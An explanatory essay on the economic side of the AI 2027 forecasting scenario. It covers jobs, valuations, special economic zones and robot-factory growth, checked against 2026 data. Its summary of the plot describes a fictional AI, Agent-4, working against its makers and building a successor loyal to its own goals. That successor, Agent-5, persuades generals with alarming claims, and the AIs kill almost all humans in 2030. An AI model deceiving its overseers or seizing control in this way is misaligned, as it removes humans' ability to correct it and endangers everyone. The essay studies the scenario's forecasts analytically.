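# Jobs, markets and the robot economy in AI 2027

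## What AI 2027 is and the order in which its economy changes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the next few years of artificial intelligence as a dated story. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and closes around 2030, when AI systems and robots do most of the world's work. It is mainly about whether people keep control of AI systems that outthink them, but it also forecasts the economy, with figures for jobs, share prices, public opinion, factories and growth. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024, published it on 3 April 2025.

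### How the authors built the story

Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter forecast that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote the content of the new scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to redraft it in a livelier style; "the fun parts of the text are his", according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. In August 2026, in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication.

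Kokotajlo and colleagues explain on the scenario's home page that they wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (four-hour role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI) and on comments from more than 100 people. Because each period takes the one before it as given, the claims about factories in 2029 hold only if the claims about AI research in 2027 do.

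Always choosing the most likely next step can make a scenario too normal, Lifland told AXRP. If each month carries a 3% chance of some drastic event, a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will never include one, although the chance of at least one over sixty months is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. Lifland and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem, but he thinks they probably did not go far enough. On the large questions, they wrote down what they thought most likely. They expected many of the individual details to be wrong and were certain that not all of them would be right.

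AI 2027 examines how fast AI improves in much more depth than how fast an economy can absorb it. Five research supplements support the narrative, covering computing power, when AI automates coding, how fast AI progresses after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. None focuses on the wider economy. The supplement on computing power includes a section on industry figures, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch contributed to the research on revenue, but the case for robot-led growth takes up only a couple of pages in an appendix.

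### OpenBrain and the two endings

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American firm leads in AI. Its rivals trail by three to nine months. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper, in late 2026. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap AI worker that can do many remote jobs. It keeps the full-strength Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 off the market and uses them for its own research.

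In October 2027 a whistleblower tells the press that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The story then splits, depending on whether a joint committee of company and government representatives decides to keep using Agent-4.

In the Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 becomes a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and gains the trust of government and business. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from an older design whose reasoning people can read. In April 2028 it reaches Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

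The two endings of AI 2027 differ less in their economies than in what happens to humanity. In both, the public has access to superhuman AI by the middle of 2028, and America and China open special economic zones, where governments waive normal regulation so that AI can direct the building of factories. The passage on job losses and soaring output in 2028 is nearly identical in both, apart from the AI's name. The economies diverge in 2029 and 2030 over who controls the proceeds and whether people survive. A reader can therefore judge most of the economic forecast without first deciding whether AI will turn against its developers.

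### Research first, the economy afterwards

One assumption about order shapes everything else. In *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research before it automates much of anything else.

Kokotajlo and colleagues track this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 by June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. In this intelligence explosion, better AIs do faster research, which yields still better AIs.

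The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace. If the multiplier is *m*, overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of roughly (*m* + 1)/2. When *m* is 10, this gives 5.5, close to AI 2027's figure of about 5.

In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the company's best programmer while working faster and more cheaply. By August AI outdoes people at every cognitive task in AI research, and in the Race ending superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the coder. The scenario's companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives a slightly longer median of about one year for the same stretch. That estimate has wide error margins and assumes no increase in the computing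 power used for training.

Much less changes outside the data centres in those months. The public has no access to OpenBrain's best systems, and nine months is too short to build many factories. Agent-3-mini strongly affects software firms once it goes on sale, but American unemployment is still well within its historic range in October 2027, two months before superintelligence.

Alexander contrasts this picture with a more gradual one in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post giving his personal opinions. The gradual view relies on two bottlenecks. AI progress is slowed by its need for computing power, because chips take time to make. Automation is slowed because factories take time to build and regulators take time to approve things. Under these constraints, AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy (including chip factories), and uses the extra output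 to get slightly better again. This process takes decades, so people see the changes coming and have time to adjust to each one.

*AI 2027* rejects the first bottleneck, arguing that cleverer researchers get more out of the same chips. The obvious objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments, so cleverness alone can achieve only so much. Alexander grants that this is partly right but replies that thinking faster must be worth something, even with a fixed stock of chips. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. That is weak support for a fiftyfold speed-up. The argument depends mainly on compounding, the idea that many small gains feed one another, which critics dispute.

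The second bottleneck still exists in the story, but it takes effect later and constrains a different kind of AI. On the gradual view, moderately capable systems try to automate an economy that slightly less capable systems have already reorganised. In *AI 2027*, a data centre full of superintelligences suddenly has to deal with ordinary factories, laws and workers. *AI 2027* argues that such systems would find ways round most delays, mainly by converting existing factories and getting governments to set aside land with few rules. The physical economy therefore changes late but abruptly.

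This order also affects what would count as evidence. If the gradual view is right, output and employment should shift roughly in step with what AI can do, but if research changes first, they may look normal until very near the end. A calm labour market in 2026 or 2027 is weak evidence against the scenario, and layoffs among programmers are weak evidence for it. The speed of research inside the leading companies is a better test, though it is harder for outsiders to measure.

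### Economic milestones, 2025 to 2030

| Date in the story | Ending | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Both | AI companies' revenues triple; yearly spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion; OpenBrain's value reaches $1 trillion |
| Late 2026 | Both | Stock market up 30% on the year; turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| July 2027 | Both | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini; hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
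| October 2027 | Both | AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment up 1% in twelve months |
| Late 2027 | Slowdown | Congress approves payments for displaced workers |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | America and China announce special economic zones; OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion, starts converting car factories to make robots |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI to the public; the zones are running; both American parties promise a basic income |
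| Mid-2028 | Race | Agent-5 reaches the public; people lose jobs while GDP soars |
| End of 2028 | Race | Factories in the special economic zones make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | Slowdown | Robots become commonplace; basic income and foreign aid end poverty; wealth inequality soars |
| Late 2029 | Race | Zones spread around the world; most people live on a basic income or only pretend to work; the Dow Jones passes one million |
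| 2030 | Race | Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean; AIs kill almost all humans |
| 2030 | Slowdown | People begin to settle the solar system |

### How firmly the authors held it

The title suggests more certainty about the year than any of the authors had. For Kokotajlo, 2027 was the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 15% to all years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 50% over the decades after. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened reaches one half only at the end of 2028. That later date is the median, which usually falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities.

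Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all cognitive work, was 2027 when the project began and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025. The AI Futures Project kept 2027 in the story partly because moving every event by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. Both medians come from its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which the team wrote after newspapers had described it as confident of 2027. The team has revised its dates several times since.

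At publication, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he and others on the team had median dates for superintelligence later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. He added that these colleagues also expected automation to go more slowly than in the story, a separate doubt that bears directly on the economic forecast.

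Kokotajlo and colleagues are also less confident about the later parts of the story. They call their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AIs speed up their own development, which makes those trends a much weaker guide. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They think it plausible that this progress could be up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from some ten weeks to five years. In the slowest case, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031 and the robot factories would follow in 2032 instead of 2028.

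The team's tabletop exercises begin in April 2027 of the story because, according to the AI Futures Project, that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Agent-3-mini, the October job figures and the whole robot economy come later. By the time the story reaches the vote in October 2027, the authors compare their task to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player.

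The people credited on AI 2027 disagreed about how fast the factory build-out would go. In his Astral Codex Ten post on his takeaways, Alexander says he is sceptical that superintelligences could convert industry in about a year. He concedes that Kokotajlo and the other forecasters had researched the question and that he could object only from "vague heuristics".

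## Jobs, the stock market and public anger in 2026 and 2027

By the end of 2026 in the story, the stock market has risen 30% in a year. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn very well. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. The leading AI company has annualised revenue (its latest month multiplied by twelve) of $55 billion and is worth $2.5 trillion. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a February post by the AI Futures Project, includes those last two figures in its review of the 2025 forecasts and list of what to watch next. By early December 2026, actual AI revenue was far above the forecast and share prices were well below it. Young people in some occupations were finding fewer jobs, for disputed reasons.

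### Share prices, revenue and valuations

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed 2025 at about 6,845. It had risen roughly 11%, to about 7,632, by around 11 November 2026, when *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on the finances of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A 30% rise would have taken the index to about 8,900. American share indexes then fell to seven-month lows on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

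*AI 2027* also named the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies leading the rally. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. By 19 November 2026, amid a scandal over its chief executive, it was worth $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The revenue forecast looked bold in April 2025 but has done much better. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow only gradually. That gave $14 billion for 2025, $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027, with much of the money coming from AI agents that companies could hire like remote staff. (The $45 billion is the total for the year. The $55 billion is annualised revenue, which is higher when a company is growing.) FutureSearch compared the forecast with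 how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. That time had been shrinking, and a company that did it in four years would set a record but still fit the trend.

OpenAI ended 2025 slightly ahead of forecast, with annualised revenue of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion by the end of July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. It passed the $55 billion forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early. On 31 October it reached about $81 billion, according to a company securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). FutureSearch forecast that OpenBrain would reach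 $100 billion in mid-2027. Anthropic needs to grow by less than a quarter to reach that figure, and it grew by that much between July and October, though the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

Investors have valued Anthropic well below the scenario's $2.5 trillion. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, ABC News put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used a share price of about $97, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion and 13.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that the company has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

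| Company and date | Annualised revenue | Value | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company in *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $2.5 trillion | 45 |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | $20 billion | $500 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | $1.3–1.75 trillion | 16–22 |

An AI company's valuation reflects both its current revenue and what investors expect later. Investors who believed in the story's 2027 would presumably pay more than 22 times revenue for the leading company. However, they have ordinary reasons for caution. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. According to EconoTimes, the company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Leads are also shorter than OpenBrain's in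 the story. The AI Futures Project judged in February that the top American companies were within two months of each other, and a small lead is worth less to shareholders because customers can easily switch.

### Fewer openings for young workers

In the story's late 2026, the market for junior engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Economists have mostly tested a broader claim, that young people fare worse in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could plausibly do more of the work. Programming ranks high on most measures of exposure.

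In the United States, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find the same damage across the workforce. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount showed no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure.

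Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole economy equally, such as a general recession, but not of shocks that happen to hit exposed occupations harder. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when interest rates were rising steeply and a pandemic hiring spree in technology was ending. Both would have hurt young programmers even without chatbots. If hiring also fell where AI can do little, as the Canadian result suggests, something else must explain at least part of the decline. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since the American gap is large and appears where the theory predicts. On this evidence, AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some occupations, though nobody knows by how much, and has not yet reduced overall employment.

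That is close to what *AI 2027* described for 2026, where AI takes some jobs and creates others. The claim that people who manage AIs are "making a killing" is harder to assess because it is about pay, and a gap in youth employment is weak evidence of what experienced engineers earn.

### Protest and public opinion

Ten thousand protesters would be a modest crowd for Washington, which has seen marches many times larger. A better measure of public anger is how many people rank AI among the country's main problems. When the team regraded its predictions in August 2026, its largest error was on this measure. The survey it had chosen to track showed no increase. The team still thought that AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. That may be true, but forecasters would also be likely to offer that explanation after a miss.

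Real voters did react, but to data centres, which became a campaign issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Tangermann reports that lawmakers who ran on opposing them will take control of Congress early in 2027. In AI 2027, Americans see AI as a scheme by big technology companies to steal their jobs, and Congress turns hostile only in October 2027, after a leak. So people can vote against AI infrastructure without naming AI as the nation's biggest problem, and before many of them have lost work to it.

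### From July to October 2027

The rest of the job forecast covers dates still in the future. In the scenario's July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals release AIs almost as good as the coding system OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as the full Agent-3 and still outperforms a typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, but consultants who can fit AI into a business do better than ever. Nearly every white-collar profession has several credible start-ups promising to replace its usual way of working. Polished video games take only a month to make. One in ten Americans, mostly young people, calls an AI "a close friend".

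OpenBrain is still unpopular. In July, 25% of Americans approve of the company, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. By August, net approval is falling towards −40%. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to a historic stock market boom and returns to its race with China. By October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators want to stop it, some of them because of lost jobs.

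Unemployment insurance would miss many of the people harmed in this scenario. In America, it generally goes to workers who have lost a job and have recent earnings. When companies stop hiring, the people hurt most are graduates who never get a first job, and they usually don't qualify.

### A quarter of remote jobs, one point of unemployment

AI 2027 states in a footnote that in October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in twelve months.

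If people could do a third of America's roughly 160 million jobs remotely, AI would be doing about 13 million of them. The labour force is around 170 million, so one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. More than 11 million people who held those jobs, or would have held them, are therefore not counted as newly unemployed. If a stricter definition counts only a tenth of jobs as remote, AI does 4 million and the gap shrinks to a little over 2 million.

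Several things could explain the gap. The 25% accumulates from 2024, whereas the one-point rise covers only the last year. AI also creates work, and someone whose job an AI has taken over may stay at the same company to supervise it. American employers hire about 5 million people a month, largely to replace those who leave, so they can eliminate millions of positions over three years without dismissing anyone. Finally, the unemployment rate counts only people looking for work, so it leaves out graduates who stay at university or stop searching.

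Slow adoption explains why the 25% is not far higher. In the story, the New York Times cites evaluations showing that OpenBrain's best AI could already automate most white-collar jobs. But that system is not for sale, Agent-3-mini has been on the market for only three months, and companies need time to reorganise around it.

The two figures can therefore both be true, and the French data show the same pattern on a small scale, with fewer young people hired and no visible fall in headcount. The 25% is harder to believe. AI could reach it by October only if the weaker AIs on sale before July had already taken over a large share of remote work, or if businesses adopted Agent-3-mini faster than they have adopted almost anything. In late 2026 researchers were still arguing over whether AI had any measurable effect beyond the youngest workers. If AI did reach 25%, a one-point rise in unemployment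 would look low. American employers cut nearly 9 million jobs in and after the recession of 2007–09, and unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. But spending collapsed in that recession, while in the story it booms, which would help displaced workers find other work.

### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project scores its forecasts by how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 the team put the overall figure at about 65%. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, but valuations were behind. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI reached it in October. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were also behind. The best AI in mid-2025 scored 74.5%, compared with a forecast of 85%.

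The total depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. By August its estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the method.

Its forecast dates moved further, both earlier and later. By August 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to about the end of 2029. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's old model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

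The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.) AIs were completing longer coding tasks than the team had expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

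The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

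All of the post's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their various extrapolations of current trends put the arrival of the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

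The white-collar milestone matters far more for employment than the research one, and the METR report bears on it only indirectly. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while people who expect a slower transition have usually placed the delay afterwards, when AI has to learn skills in fields where data are harder to collect. The report therefore gives them no reason to drop that view. This objection is sound, and it applies directly to the 25% figure, because AI could transform a few laboratories in 2027 while most offices carry on much as before.

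Other observers have moved closer to the team's view without fully adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. In a discussion published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

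## Special economic zones and robot factories from 2028 to 2030

Until 2028, the AIs in *AI 2027* do almost all their work on computers. To expand beyond that, they need land, mines and machines, and the usual permits would take years. *AI 2027* uses an arms race to explain how they avoid this delay. In the Race ending, Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons to counter them. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By mid-2028, both governments have created networks of special economic zones, with AI as central planner. In the Slowdown ending, the zones are created in February 2028, after the American president decides to outbuild China instead of seeking a compromise.

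### How the zones work

Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, illustrates why it might in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* with a hypothetical robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. If the robot could do the worker's job around the clock, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At a price of $200,000, that would take about nine months.

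There are few robots at first, so people do most of the building. Workers who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay and a share of the profits. The AI watches them through phones and augmented-reality glasses and tells them which part to fit where, while other copies of it call suppliers to track every delivery. Binder also expects an early rush for human labour, with investors bidding against each other for construction workers and machinery.

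The new factories make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. Some of the output is consumer goods and weapons, but most of it is more manufacturing capacity. Many of the robots look nothing like people, including self-driving vehicles and fixed machine tools such as metal printers far more precise than today's. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides such growth into three stages: people working under AI direction, then fully autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. In *AI 2027*, the economy goes through at least the first two stages in under two years.

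The arms race starts the build-out, but the factories keep multiplying after America and China make peace, which happens in July 2028 in the Slowdown ending and in 2029 in the Race ending. By then early investors have made so much money that other countries want zones of their own. Binder thinks competition would make a ban on the robots hard to sustain even without a military threat, because a state that kept them out would see its neighbours get rich.

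### A million robots a month

American factories build about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if OpenBrain bought and converted a tenth of them, it might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it could pay with a fraction of 1% of its shares. Half a percent would be $50 billion, and a new car plant costs a few billion.

The story then goes well beyond this figure. In the Slowdown ending, forecasters expect a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, and in the Race ending, the zones reach that rate by the end of that year. *AI 2027* does not explain the extra factor of ten. Weight could account for it, since a two-ton car weighs as much as 25 or 30 human-sized robots. But a humanoid robot has dozens of motorised joints, so a million humanoids a month would need tens of millions of precise motors and gears, which car plants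 are not equipped to make. The million also includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment, so the total means little unless we know the mix.

Kokotajlo and colleagues model the conversion on American carmakers' switch to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and assume that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942 and reached its goal of one an hour in 1944. That took about three years, so a conversion five times faster would take about seven months. The Race ending roughly fits this, going from new zones in mid-2028 to a million robots a month by December. The Slowdown ending allows only four or five months, closer to eight times the wartime pace.

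Willow Run was a new plant, and converting an existing one should be quicker. But total American aircraft production rose less than fourfold between 1941 and 1944, from about 26,000 a year to 96,000, even though the government bought nearly everything and had stopped civilian car production. Robot production in AI 2027 has to grow by much more than that.

As evidence that better management can speed up construction this much, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They treat the claim with great caution and say they would otherwise forecast much faster growth. Another reason for caution is that Musk's team was assembling chips and generators that other companies had already made. Its speed is weak evidence of how fast those suppliers could have increased their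 own production, and the robot factories would depend on such increases.

Real production in 2026 is far lower, and Binder calls current robot output "near zero". Manufacturers shipped on the order of ten thousand humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, about a thousandth of the yearly output in the story. Conventional industrial robots are a fairer comparison, because the story's million robots a month include factory equipment. Factories install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, so output would have to rise more than twentyfold.

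Several things hold production back:

- **Skill.** According to Binder, today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Few buyers would want millions of them until they can do much more.
- **Price.** Full-size humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer version of Binder's analysis, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. Mass production should reduce this sharply. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.
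- **Machine tools.** Binder notes that the tools needed to make robots are themselves in short supply.
- **Chips.** In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced chips could be the main limit, because their production is very complex and takes a long time to expand. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up.
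- **Magnets.** Robot motors use powerful magnets made from rare earths, most of which China processes. This would be an awkward dependency for American zones in an arms race with China. *AI 2027* imagines robots mining the seabed for rare minerals, but only after the robot economy has outgrown existing mines.

### How fast a robot economy could double

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy of late 2028 would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous. In the scenario it grows faster, because it can buy supplies and strip equipment from the human economy. They base the one-year estimate on how quickly a car factory produces its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They guess the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million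 square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, so the factory would make its own weight in cars in about five months.

But a car plant cannot make another car plant on its own, because it buys steel, aluminium, chips and electricity from outside. The comparison leaves out the mills, mines, power stations and parts suppliers it depends on. Including those would make the doubling time longer, perhaps by several times.

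A textbook growth formula, which *AI 2027* does not use, takes in the whole economy:

growth = share of output reinvested ÷ (capital ÷ yearly output) − depreciation

Suppose a robot economy reinvests everything it makes and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Suppose also that it needs $3 of capital for each $1 of yearly output, roughly the ratio in rich countries today. It would grow by 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28% a year, and double in about two and a half years. To double in one year, it would have to grow at a continuous rate of 69%, which would require cutting the capital needed for each $1 of yearly output to about $1.35.

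A ratio that low is more plausible than it sounds, because today's capital includes houses, shops and offices, which robots hardly need, and many factories stand idle at night. Binder therefore uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it kept every industry in proportion. In his calculation, the economy doubles about once a year, with no new inventions and no superintelligence. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year for factories running at emergency levels, or doubling in under eleven months. That rate corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 in the simple formula.

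Less favourable assumptions slow this down without stopping it:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times more, and factories keep today's hours | Just over 2 years |

Construction delays matter more than poorer ores. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, but a factory that takes two years to build produces nothing during that time, while the rest of the economy doubles. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. With realistic delays, Binder still estimates a doubling time of well under two years.

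All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more metalworking and machinery than America has now. Growth from today's economy would be slower. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double, while electricity generation would double in about four years and again in two more. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, whereas in *AI 2027* it reaches a rate of 12 million a year within months.

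Binder's work therefore supports the annual doubling in *AI 2027* but not how soon it begins. Binder assumes only human-level AI and today's production methods, so superintelligent designers might well shorten the transition. But nobody has shown that they could shorten it from years to months, and *AI 2027* gives only one figure for the speedup, a guess of five times the wartime pace.

### From the zones to the oceans

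Kokotajlo and colleagues say that growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years. At 32 times that speed, it would double about every 7.6 months, so output would roughly triple each year.

Even an economy that doubles every 7.6 months would grow too slowly to match the end of the Race scenario. Between the end of 2028 and early 2030, it would grow about fourfold at most, and one that doubles every year would grow a little more than twofold. In the scenario, the robot economy has filled the original zones, new zones around the world and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030.

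If "large parts" of the ocean means a tenth of it, the zones would have to reach 36 million square kilometres in about fourteen months. If they covered 10,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028, about the area of Lebanon, their area would have to double almost twelve times, or about once every five weeks. If they started at a million square kilometres, twice the area of Spain, it would still have to double more than once every three months.

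*AI 2027* does consider growth as fast as doubling every five weeks. Its appendix cites plants and insects that double in weeks, and describes a hypothetical artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Forethought also thinks the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. But that is about 200 times faster than today's economy for a five-week doubling, not the stated 32 times. The robots might spread thinly, for example as floating solar panels, which would take less material. Otherwise, the ocean passage needs a technological leap that the growth figure leaves out. The Slowdown ending has no such passage, so it avoids the problem.

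### Jobs, incomes and the Dow

Job losses accelerate in early 2028, and most Americans want AI development to stop. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain's net approval is about −20% in March, better than the previous summer, and the vice president trails badly in his run for president. By September the government has released more information and made peace with China. He leads by five points that month and wins easily in November.

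Government money does much to calm people. Tax revenue grows as fast as GDP, and politicians with superintelligent advisers become unusually generous to people who have lost their jobs. By late 2029 in the Race ending, most people either live on a luxurious basic income or pretend to do jobs that AIs actually do. A few still trade with the robots, for instance by collecting old equipment for scrap. In the Slowdown ending, some people take makeshift government jobs and others live on a basic income, while foreign aid ends poverty in developing countries.

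Binder's analysis suggests that physical goods would become more expensive while investors are buying up machinery and materials, so a fixed basic income would buy less just as millions of people came to depend on it. If total production takes several years to double, most of the improvement in poor countries in 2029 would have to come from sharing existing output rather than from producing more. Such sharing is possible, but it is a political forecast, and *AI 2027* supports it mainly by assuming that AI advisers make politicians generous.

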